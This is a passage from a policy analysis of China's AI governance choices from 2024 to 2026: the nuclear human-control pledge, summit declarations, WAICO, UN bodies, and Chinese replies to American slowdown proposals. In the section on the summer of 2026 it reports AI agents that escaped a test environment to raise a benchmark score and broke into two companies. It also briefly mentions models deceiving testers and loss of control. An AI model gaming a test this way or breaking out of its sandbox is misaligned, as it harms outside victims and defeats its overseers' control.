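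China was friendlier to a broader resolution, on military AI in general, that the Assembly also adopted in 2025. The resolution called for informal exchanges in Geneva and passed with 167 states in favour, five against and five abstaining. The United Nations lists the United States and Russia among the opponents. It does not list China as opposing or abstaining, so China probably voted in favour. The American delegation had warned that the text risked leading to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. By 2025, China was therefore more accommodating than the United States on military AI at the UN. Talks in Geneva would demand little of China, and American opposition made the vote an easy way to look responsible.

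The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty held their periodic review conference in spring 2026, amid what Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) called "rising tensions and conflicts". In its national report to the conference, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs restated the policy of never being the first to use nuclear weapons. This restrains use much more than the Lima agreement does. It would rule out most of the ways China might start a nuclear war, whether a person or a machine made the decision. But other governments cannot verify either commitment, and the no-first-use policy does not limit how many weapons China builds.

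States without nuclear weapons have continued to press the issue. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called for human control over all nuclear weapons, as Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* reported. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### A first step or a free promise

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called the Lima statement "an important step forward" and pointed out that the United States and China had never made it before (White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024)). He had an obvious interest in presenting it well, but some outsiders agreed. Nover, in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called it "a big victory" for Biden. The Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines* was more restrained, finding that the American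 readout largely repeated the one from Woodside and that human control was the one notable development.

One reason for scepticism is that neither side gave up much. The United States already had a broader policy, so it did not have to change anything. China's leaders have always kept nuclear weapons under tight central control, and given the command culture Kania described, they are unlikely to want a computer that can start a nuclear war without Xi's approval.

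Unlike a slowdown, keeping humans in charge of nuclear launch does not require either country to trust or inspect the other. Suppose the outcome is worth 4 to each country if both keep human control and 1 if both automate launch. If only one automates, the outcome is worth 2 to that country, because its own software might start a war by mistake, and 3 to the other. Each country is then better off keeping human control whatever its rival does, since it gets 4 rather than 2 if the rival also keeps it and 3 rather than 1 if the rival automates.

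These payoffs may not be quite right for China. A leader who fears that a surprise attack would kill everyone able to order retaliation has a reason to automate it, and this fear led to Perimeter. The fear should be stronger in a country that has promised not to strike first and has fewer weapons than its rival. A few Chinese planners might therefore have wanted an option that Xi's sentence seems to exclude. But China has other ways to protect its ability to retaliate, such as submarines, mobile missiles and officers with orders prepared in advance. The commitment to human control probably reduced China's flexibility a little without ruling out anything it was counting on.

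A better argument for the Lima statement is that a promise that is easy to keep now can become hard to keep later. The Arms Control Association cites experts who consider language models too brittle and opaque to trust with intelligence analysis for nuclear decisions. As long as that is true, no sensible general wants one involved in launch decisions. If AI becomes much faster and more reliable than any staff officer, the temptation to rely on it will grow. It will then help that both presidents have already ruled out its most dangerous use, because a government that tried to reverse the policy would have to contradict its own leader's public statement.

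The Biden–Xi statement also gave Mexico a precedent to cite at the UN and put pressure on Russia, which had made no comparable promise to the United States. However, the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states still limited what the UN resolution could achieve. The votes support this view, since the states that would have to change their behaviour did not vote for it.

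Xi was probably sincere in Lima, because the promise suited him. China's later choices don't contradict that. It has accepted human control in its narrowest form and avoided versions that would cover early warning, require disclosure or give other countries a say. Washington and Beijing reached a further understanding on AI in November 2026, but a nuclear commitment that required some concession would be much more telling. For example, each side could agree to notify the other before connecting an AI system to its early-warning network. This wouldn't restrict improvements to frontier models, but China would have to reveal something it would rather keep secret, in return for the same from the United States.

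## The Paris declaration and China's own governance bodies, 2025–2026

Three months after Lima, China endorsed the closing statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that began at Bletchley. Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing, who attended as Xi's special envoy, far outranked the vice-minister China had sent to Bletchley, but Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* describes the Chinese delegation as low-key. Over the next year and a half, Beijing put more visible effort into bodies and plans of its own. Chinese institutions formed a safety association, a conference in Shanghai published a global action plan, and China founded an intergovernmental organisation.

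### Paris and New Delhi: more signatures, fewer warnings

The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) is mostly about spreading the benefits of AI. Its signatories wanted to make the technology more accessible, avoid market concentration, improve its effects on work and limit its environmental costs. Safety appears mainly in a list of desirable qualities, next to openness and ethics. The signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments companies made there. They also promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", essentially false and misleading content.

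At Bletchley, China had accepted that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm, even by accident, and that cybersecurity and biotechnology were the most worrying areas. The Paris signatories repeated none of this. Krishnamurthy reported in *AI Action Summit* that the summit had sidelined discussion of AI risks.

China's signature in Paris in 2025 is therefore weaker evidence of its position on restraint than its signature at Bletchley in 2023. At Bletchley it made a small concession about the danger of frontier AI, which other governments can cite. It conceded almost nothing in Paris and gained support for wider access and less concentrated markets, which suit a country whose companies are trying to catch up with American ones. The one risk the signatories singled out was also easy for Beijing to accept, because Chinese regulators already police online content closely for their own reasons.

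The United States and Britain did not sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. The United States seems to have objected to what the statement might lead to, judging by Vice-President JD Vance's speech at the summit. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and he advised other governments against working with authoritarian regimes on the technology. The statement set no limits, so signing it does not show that China was readier than Britain or the United States to accept them. HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* counts 64 signatories, including the European Union and the African Union Commission.

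India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026. This time the United States and Britain joined China in endorsing the declaration, along with other countries and international organisations, for a total of 88. The declaration covered skills, access to AI resources, energy efficiency and science, among other topics. Its security measures were voluntary and relied heavily on industry, and it set no threshold at which developers would have to stop.

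Between 2023 and 2026 the number of endorsements roughly tripled, while the summits' warnings about catastrophe faded. The two trends are probably connected, since countries are more willing to sign a text that commits them to little. Beijing and Washington both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but for the same reason this is weak evidence that they were moving towards mutual restraint.

### A Chinese counterpart to the AI safety institutes

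China also used the Paris summit to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association. Britain, the United States and several other countries had set up government institutes to study and test advanced models, and these institutes had formed a network without China. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) says the association appears to be the Chinese government's equivalent of these institutes, meant to let China take part in international discussions.

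The association is a coalition of existing institutions. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, Tsinghua University is the hub and provides the association's official address, its telephone number and many of its leading staff. Other members include Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and CAICT, the industry ministry's research institute. The last word of the association's Chinese name means "network", which describes it better than "association". *Anquan*, the word for "safety" in the name, also means "security", so it covers both a model that escapes its makers' control and one that leaks state secrets.

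The association's main function so far has been to bring these institutions together and give foreigners someone to talk to. On 11 February 2025 it held an official side event at the Paris summit on the theme "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application", according to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance's *China AI Development and Safety Association Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). The theme is a curious one for a safety institute's first appearance abroad, but the association's name and purpose cover development as well as safety.

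The association's members have published the most important Chinese safety work under their own names. Shanghai AI Laboratory produced the risk framework with red and yellow zones and the evaluations based on it, and CAICT helped write the industry's safety commitments. The association has no regulatory power, so it can't order a company to stop training a model or to hand one over for testing. Singer and colleagues expected it to face substantial challenges at home and geopolitical tension abroad.

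Even so, if the two governments ever had to compare test results or design inspections, the association's members could supply many of the Chinese experts, though its existence doesn't show that the Chinese government wants them to do so.

### The Action Plan of July 2025

On 26 July 2025, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The conference published the 13-point *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025) the same day. The plan is addressed to "all parties" and has no list of signatories, so it is best read as a statement of what China wanted. Eight of its clauses concern risk or restraint.

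| Clause | What it calls for | What it would mean for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | "Bold experimentation" and fewer technology barriers | Faster development |
| 4 | Faster construction of data centres, power supplies and networks | More computing power for AI, with no ceiling |
| 5 | Open-source platforms, with safety guidelines, and free exchange of "non-sensitive" technology | Some room to withhold dangerous technology |
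| 9 | Regular safety assessments of AI in public services | Checks on use by governments |
| 10 | Risk assessment, testing, different rules for different levels of risk, and emergency response | Groundwork for limits, but no limit |
| 11 | Support for a UN scientific panel and a UN dialogue on AI | Shared study and talks |
| 12 | Platforms for mutual recognition of safety assessments | Possible help with verification |
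| 13 | Exchanges among companies, researchers and officials | Talks |

Clause 10, the most important of these, asks countries to explore "categorized and tiered management". Under such a system, a government might allow a weak model onto the market after routine checks but require special approval for one that could help an amateur make a pathogen. The top tier could work like the red zone in the framework that Shanghai AI Laboratory published the same month. The Action Plan does not describe the tiers and leaves each country to decide what belongs in them.

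They also wanted countries to share information about AI safety threats and develop emergency responses. If criminals used an AI agent to attack hospitals in several countries, for example, the first government to notice could warn the rest. Such cooperation is worthwhile, requires little trust between rivals, and would not slow anyone's research.

Mutual recognition of safety assessments requires trust in the tester, so it falls short of verification between rivals, which has to work without trust. If a Chinese laboratory tested a model that a ministry in Kenya wanted to use, for example, Kenya would accept the laboratory's results and save the cost of repeating the tests. The drafters listed the idea among ways to support developing countries. It could help in dealings between China and the United States only if the two sides first watched each other's testers at work or agreed on tests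 that both could repeat.

Chinese officials heard blunter warnings at the same conference. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* reports that Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, spoke about the risk of losing control of self-improving AI. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and neural network pioneer, discussed safety with officials in private. The drafters did not mention self-improving AI or a possible catastrophe. They called for AI to be controllable, as Xi's initiative had in 2023. Clauses 2 and 4 would be hard to reconcile with a slowdown, while clause 10 would be compatible with slowing down or continuing at the same pace.

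### WAICO: a treaty without limits

Li's proposal became the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) a year later. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to promote cooperation and global governance and to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction".

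*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* lists WAICO's original signatories and eight countries that joined soon afterwards. SESEC, the project that published it, follows Chinese standards policy for European bodies.

| Region, as SESEC groups them | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Joined soon afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
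| Africa | South Africa, Kenya, Ethiopia, Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, Congo (Brazzaville) | Tanzania, Sudan, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members. The table does not include the United States or any other major Western democracy.

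WAICO has a Council, which makes decisions, and a Secretariat, which carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and international organisations as observers. SESEC lists three priorities for WAICO: helping countries build their AI capabilities, matching those that need technology with those that can supply it, and supporting the UN's work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of post-Soviet states, adds that WAICO is meant to harmonise technical standards, make AI systems work together and support open-source software.

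None of these functions involves capping model capabilities, inspecting laboratories or monitoring data centres. Chinese state media presented this as an attraction. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) said membership would not place "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on any country's AI development or affect its cooperation with non-members. "Unnecessary" leaves some room for constraints that members consider necessary, and the Council could presumably create a working group to discuss them. But a country that joined after reading this assurance could reasonably object if WAICO then tried to slow its AI industry.

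SESEC notes that most WAICO members have limited technological capabilities, so a limit agreed there would hold back China and hardly anyone else, while American companies carried on. If Beijing wanted a mutual slowdown, it would have to negotiate one elsewhere or persuade Washington to join WAICO.

On 6 November 2026, the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026)). China was the first member to do so. Three days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would work to get the organisation operating and would focus on practical cooperation with developing countries (Yicai's *中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Beijing is therefore willing to accept legal obligations on AI, but this treaty is mainly about sharing technology. The statements China endorsed at Bletchley and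 Lima, which dealt with catastrophic risk and nuclear weapons, were only political promises.

### The UN panel, the Global Dialogue and loss of control

China's Action Plan called the UN the main channel for governing AI and backed two new UN bodies, which the General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and summarise research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. They publish an annual report that may inform policy but not prescribe it. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments and others discuss such findings, and the Assembly scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI.

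In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel with 117 votes in favour, including China's. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The 40 members include two Americans and two Chinese: Song Haitao, who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, and Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba's cloud computing business.

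The panel might help with a slowdown indirectly. If its members agreed that a particular kind of training was likely to produce systems nobody could control, leaders in both countries would find it harder to dismiss the danger as the other side's propaganda. But the panel has no right to examine unreleased models, so it cannot tell either government whether the other is keeping a promise. China also gave up little by voting for the panel.

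Chinese representatives at the UN had talked about loss of control before either body existed. In July 2023, three months before Xi's initiative, the Security Council held its first meeting on AI. China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, compared the technology to a horse that might run away. He argued that governments must prevent risks beyond human control and ensure that people could halt AI at critical moments. He did not say who would decide that a critical moment had arrived or whether one country should stop if another did not. In a briefing quoted by MIRI, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told the Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and the long term. Zeng was speaking as an expert, so his much stronger warning did not commit the government.

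Xi referred to loss of control at the Shanghai conference the day after the WAICO signing. DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* notes that he had already warned about it at a Politburo study session in January, when discussing future technologies in general. In July he also distinguished between "inherent" risks and secondary ones. An inherent risk could be a flaw in how a model works, such as a tendency to deceive its testers, and a secondary risk could be job losses once companies adopt it. The distinction is some evidence that Xi, or whoever drafted the speech, was thinking about the design of AI systems as well as their use.

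Chinese regulators have been slower to act on that concern. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* found that they still concentrated on information security and politically sensitive content. It concluded that foreign proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to make much progress in China. Joint work against criminals and terrorists who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks, it found, had better prospects. That seems right for the near future. Such work could include limits on who may use the most dangerous models, but both countries could keep training stronger ones.

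### Help for poorer countries, or a coalition against American controls

Nearly all of China's proposals in these years dealt with access to AI and with open models. When Xi announced WAICO, he called it an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reported that developing countries would also get 5,000 places in AI training over the next five years. In a plan published the same day, the Chinese government promised to improve access to computing power, supply more high-quality data and promote open-source development (Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026)).

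Developing countries need this help. A health ministry in Zambia could not afford to train a frontier model, but it could download an open one, adapt it to local languages and run it on its own servers. No foreign company could then raise the price or cut off the service. Others share China's concern. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted by consensus a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity in developing countries, which the United States co-sponsored. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the WAICO signing and said at the conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies."

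China's own offer of 5,000 places over five years, or 1,000 a year, was modest by comparison. Even if China reserved all of them for WAICO's 37 other members, each would get about 27 a year.

The other explanation is that China was gathering support against American controls on chips and AI models. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* contrasts a Chinese path for global governance, based on open source and inclusive development, with an American one based on export controls. It says Beijing describes the controls as an attempt to preserve technological hegemony. The Action Plan's call to "reduce and remove technology barriers" fits this explanation, as does Xi's 2023 complaint about exclusive groups. China can also use safety as an argument against the controls. Asia Society's account of the 2026 conference includes the claim that limits on computing power can make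 AI less safe, because they leave laboratories with less of it for testing.

WAICO's membership supports both explanations. Russia, Iran, Belarus, Cuba and Venezuela have long-running disputes with Washington and would welcome a group that opposes US sanctions and export restrictions. But Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Vietnam have no obvious wish to join an anti-American bloc and are more likely to want cheap technology. The members could do little to break the chip controls, because Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which make most of the advanced chips or the machines that produce them, have not joined. But they can offer China diplomatic support, customers for its models and agreement on technical standards that its companies already use.

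European analysts disagree about how much that matters. One contributor to CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the Future of AI Governance* sees WAICO as built to make Beijing's alternative to rights-based governance seem normal, while another suggests it may be wrong to start by treating WAICO mainly as a norm-setting body. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO's members will have a real say or end up adopting Chinese standards.

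China probably has both motives. Developing countries' needs explain well why so many governments joined. But Beijing's wish for influence, and for partners who share its objections to American policy, better explains why it founded a separate organisation outside the UN while calling the UN the main channel. China also has a commercial motive, because free models attract users who might otherwise choose better-known American companies.

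Neither motive would necessarily prevent a slowdown. China could train engineers from Kenya, share data and give away its existing models while it stopped training stronger ones. It would find it harder to accept a deal that froze frontier AI development and kept the chip controls in place, because it has told its partners for three years that such controls are unjust. China would also have to change its practice of open release if the models became dangerous enough. The Action Plan calls only for the free exchange of "non-sensitive" technology, so Beijing could withhold such models without abandoning its principle.

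## Beijing's answer to the American calls for a slowdown, September–December 2026

In the summer of 2026, as China was launching WAICO, people at the leading American AI companies began asking for ways to slow AI development. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported that on 4 June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated agreement to temporarily pause, or at least slow, the development of new frontier models. The company feared that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight.

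On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test, had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause training, and that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare.

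### What the Americans wanted China to do

A week later, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, including Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Willison, 2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this was a request to prepare for a slowdown, not to begin one. It did not mention China, although an international effort to pace AI would hardly work without China.

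Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had, but he did not want companies to stop training models.

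Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to work with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while recognizing how hard it would be to check that they complied. Only this last step involved China, and Amodei did not specify in his outline what China would have to limit or what it would receive in return.

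Amodei was more specific about holding China back, urging Washington to keep restricting exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. He predicted that his measures would "slow China's progress enough to widen America's lead significantly" over the next three to five years. As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, the lead mattered so much to the plan because, Amodei argued, democracies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead, or Chinese projects would overtake them.

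By this reasoning, if American companies were nine months ahead, they could take up to nine months longer over their next models. If the chip controls delayed Chinese developers by another six months, the Americans could take fifteen. American companies would be slowing down by choice, but they would gain part of the time to do so by slowing China down against its will. Bauschard adds that a very large American lead might tempt Beijing to act before the advantage became permanent.

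On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, summarised the third step as coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". He called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build it first. That is hard to reconcile with his reported support for a verifiable global freeze. Most of the new essay was about American legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its five principles as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier.

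Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objected that Amodei said little about international coordination. Lifland argued that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, so China would have to take part.

| Appeal | What China would do | What China would get |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 4 June | Join a coordinated pause or slowdown | The same restraint from others |
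| Employees' letter, 28 July | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Amodei, 12 September | Coordinate with democracies, with checks on compliance | An American slowdown no longer than the American lead, with chip controls still in place |
| Amodei, 30 November | Coordinate on safety | Cooperation on safety, with chip controls still in place |

Anthropic's June appeal was the closest of the four to a reciprocal deal, but a company cannot make a deal with China on behalf of the United States. In both essays, Amodei treated China as a rival to be held back now and a possible partner later.

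### The foreign ministry's reply

Two days after the September essay, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry responded to it when answering a reporter's question. According to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and said that the development of AI affected the well-being of all humanity. He called on all parties to promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

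It is unclear whether Guo was rejecting the proposed slowdown or the chip controls. Xinhua presented the remarks as a response to company leaders who wanted to slow AI down, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had agreed with Amodei, and did not mention the chip controls. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) described them as a response to Amodei's demand for continued restrictions on chips. Guo's words fit either account, though "confrontation" and "vicious competition" make more sense as criticisms of a plan to widen the American lead than of a proposal to slow down. "Fear-mongering" could refer to Amodei's warnings about AI or to his warnings about China.

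In the remarks Xinhua reported, Guo neither ruled out a slowdown nor said that China would consider one if the United States slowed down too. He showed no interest in the idea. But Xi was due to meet Donald Trump in Washington ten days later and hoped to get the chip controls loosened, so a spokesperson would have had little reason to volunteer a position before then.

The essay also appeared just after American agencies had accused Chinese companies of aggressive "distillation", which means training a model on the answers of stronger ones, in this case Claude and GPT. China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless. According to a summary of her view in The News International, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute said Beijing saw an irony in American requests for cooperation while Washington restricted the computing power that cooperation would need.

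### Safety talk as rivalry

State media were blunter than the ministry. A Global Times editorial called the essay containment in disguise and a Cold War playbook for governing AI. The newspaper's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and included replies from three Chinese experts.

Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, thought Amodei had contradicted himself by admitting that a global slowdown required China's cooperation while advocating restrictions to slow China's progress. Pressure and negotiation can be combined, as in 1979, when NATO announced that it would station new missiles in Europe and offered to limit them if the Soviet Union limited its own. But Amodei wanted to keep the chip controls even while coordinating with China, so Xiang's complaint is fair to the extent that Beijing could not get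 the controls lifted by cooperating.

The other two experts focused on commercial motives. Liu Shaoshan, who directs robotics research at a Shenzhen institute and once worked with Amodei, argued that a company gains political importance and a higher valuation if people believe its technology will decide the fate of nations. Xiao Qian, vice-dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, said Anthropic faced growing competition from cheap, open Chinese models and wanted to protect its advantage. Global Times cited similar criticism from Americans, including the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, and noted that Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public.

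Amodei's commercial interest in restricting Chinese competitors doesn't make his warnings false, and Chinese companies have just as strong an interest in dismissing them. Liu himself warned that the long-term risks deserved serious attention. These experts objected more to Amodei's motives and the restrictions on China than to the idea that AI is moving too fast. Their objections would be much weaker against a government offer that included some relief from the chip controls.

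Statements by Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the American calls easy to distrust. In a policy paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A few days after his September essay, Amodei told CBS News that he had "a hawkish position on China". Shultz (2026) recounts the remark with some scorn in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*.

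A policy adviser's letter in Singapore's Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), argued that nobody could expect China to negotiate after Amodei had called it "authoritarian" and a "grave danger". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, but acknowledged that the study did not cover political leaders. Beijing has negotiated with Americans who called it worse things. The language probably matters less than the chips, though Chinese officials can easily use it to avoid discussing the proposal.

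### The Security Council, 23 September

Amodei made a different proposal when he and Altman addressed the UN Security Council. In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Amodei suggested starting with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would next build systems to verify each other's commitments, and then a global alert system.

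This was closer to what China says it wants than either of his essays, because the same rules would apply to everyone. A ban on AI-made biological weapons would require the major powers to give up very little, since all five permanent members of the Council already belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which outlaws the weapons however anyone designs them. The ban would be more useful as practice. Inspectors and officials could learn to check a promise that neither side had much reason to break before trying to check one about frontier models.

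It would be difficult practice, though. The convention has no inspection system, and the United States rejected a draft protocol to create one in 2001. Detecting a forbidden use of AI could be even harder, because a scientist designing a vaccine and one designing a weapon might ask a model some of the same questions.

Altman called for fast, shared reporting of AI incidents, similar to the exchange of threat information in China's 2025 Action Plan. But China and the United States would each have to admit embarrassing failures, and neither could be sure the other was reporting all of its own. Altman also told the Council that OpenAI had slowed its development before and would do so again.

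Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, spoke at the same meeting. According to Xinhua, he said countries should be cautious and responsible in developing and using military AI, avoid strategic misjudgement and an arms race, and ensure that humans always have final decision-making power. He opposed using AI weapons for indiscriminate attacks or deliberate attacks on civilians.

On its face, Fu's principle of human control is broader than the one Xi accepted in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Fu did not say what counts as a final decision, so his principle might still allow a swarm that nobody can recall after launch. China has been warning of an arms race since 2021 without proposing limits on what countries build.

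Fu spent more of the speech on access to technology. He said that every country had the right to choose its own AI products, and that it was wrong to form exclusive "small circles" or force others to take sides. He also said AI should not become a game for rich countries and rich people. He encouraged open-source development and invited more countries to join WAICO. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against both "inherent" and secondary risks, a distinction Xi had drawn in July. This call is compatible with Altman's proposal on incidents.

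Xinhua's account includes no answer to Amodei's verification proposal and does not mention a slowdown. This silence is weak evidence of opposition, because ambassadors at these meetings usually read a text their capital approved in advance, and few would improvise a reply to a company executive.

Fu had another opportunity on 24 November, in a Council debate on resolving conflicts at a time of rapid technological change. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that he warned that AI and unmanned systems could escalate conflicts. He also objected to stretching the idea of national security too far, putting up technological barriers and using a technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty. Again, Xinhua reported nothing about verification or the pace of development. After two months, Beijing could have prepared a response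 to Amodei's idea if it had wanted to encourage it.

China had allies in the chamber. Pakistan, a founding member of WAICO, warned that measures taken in the name of safety "must not become instruments of denial of technology". Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told the Council that his team had tried to use closed American models to defend itself against OpenAI's agents, but had used an open Chinese model instead because the American models' safeguards blocked the requests. This was a better argument for open models than anything in Fu's speech, because Hugging Face was the victim of an incident that Amodei had cited as a reason to slow down.

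### Hong Kong, 2 December

Two days after Amodei's second essay, Chinese experts discussed the American appeals in much more detail at the International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum in Hong Kong. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) relays the South China Morning Post's reporting from the meeting.

By then the Americans could point to actions as well as statements. Amodei had announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, partly to fix security problems. He also proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using major new capabilities. Altman wrote that OpenAI had slowed its internal development "at a real competitive cost".

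None of this persuaded Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that mere concerns did not justify restrictions that held it back. But he accepted restrictions on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives.

That exception could be important. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about AI systems that build their own successors, which the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with. A system that redesigns itself could easily exceed its original design, so Gao's rule might restrict some of the same research that Amodei wanted to put under a speed limit. They disagree mainly about timing. Gao would act against particular systems once they had dangerous abilities, whereas Amodei would slow the whole frontier before such abilities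 appeared.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI development, rather than a few chief executives. He wanted governments to treat AI like civil aviation, with strict safety requirements and plenty of room for innovation. Market forces are a poor guide to pace, since a company that loses customers by being careful has a reason to hurry. The aviation standard is demanding, because an airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified it, and regulators can ground it later. In March 2019, China was the first country to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after its second fatal crash. A comparable rule for AI would let regulators block or withdraw any dangerous model, although companies could still develop new ones as fast as they liked.

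The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, was more cautious, warning that the companies behind the leading models might not know in advance when a model would exceed the boundaries they had set. This is a serious problem for Gao's approach, because developers cannot restrict only the dangerous systems if they cannot tell beforehand which ones will be dangerous. A general slowdown then looks more reasonable, though Xue did not draw that conclusion in the published account.

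Xue had signed three of the first four IDAIS statements, while Gao and Gong had signed none, so the panel represented the disagreement among senior Chinese experts fairly well. Zeng Yi, who had said earlier in the year that it would be better to "slow down a bit" with superintelligence, disagrees with Gao more than Xue does. Faisal's summary that Beijing's advisers want safeguards without a slowdown describes Gao and Gong well but leaves out this minority.

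Gao's views probably carry weight in Beijing, but he was speaking as an adviser in answer to two American executives. Nobody asked him about a mutual slowdown with inspections. His reaction does suggest that delays of a few weeks, which no Chinese expert could verify, will not persuade people like him that the United States is holding back.

### No offer from Washington

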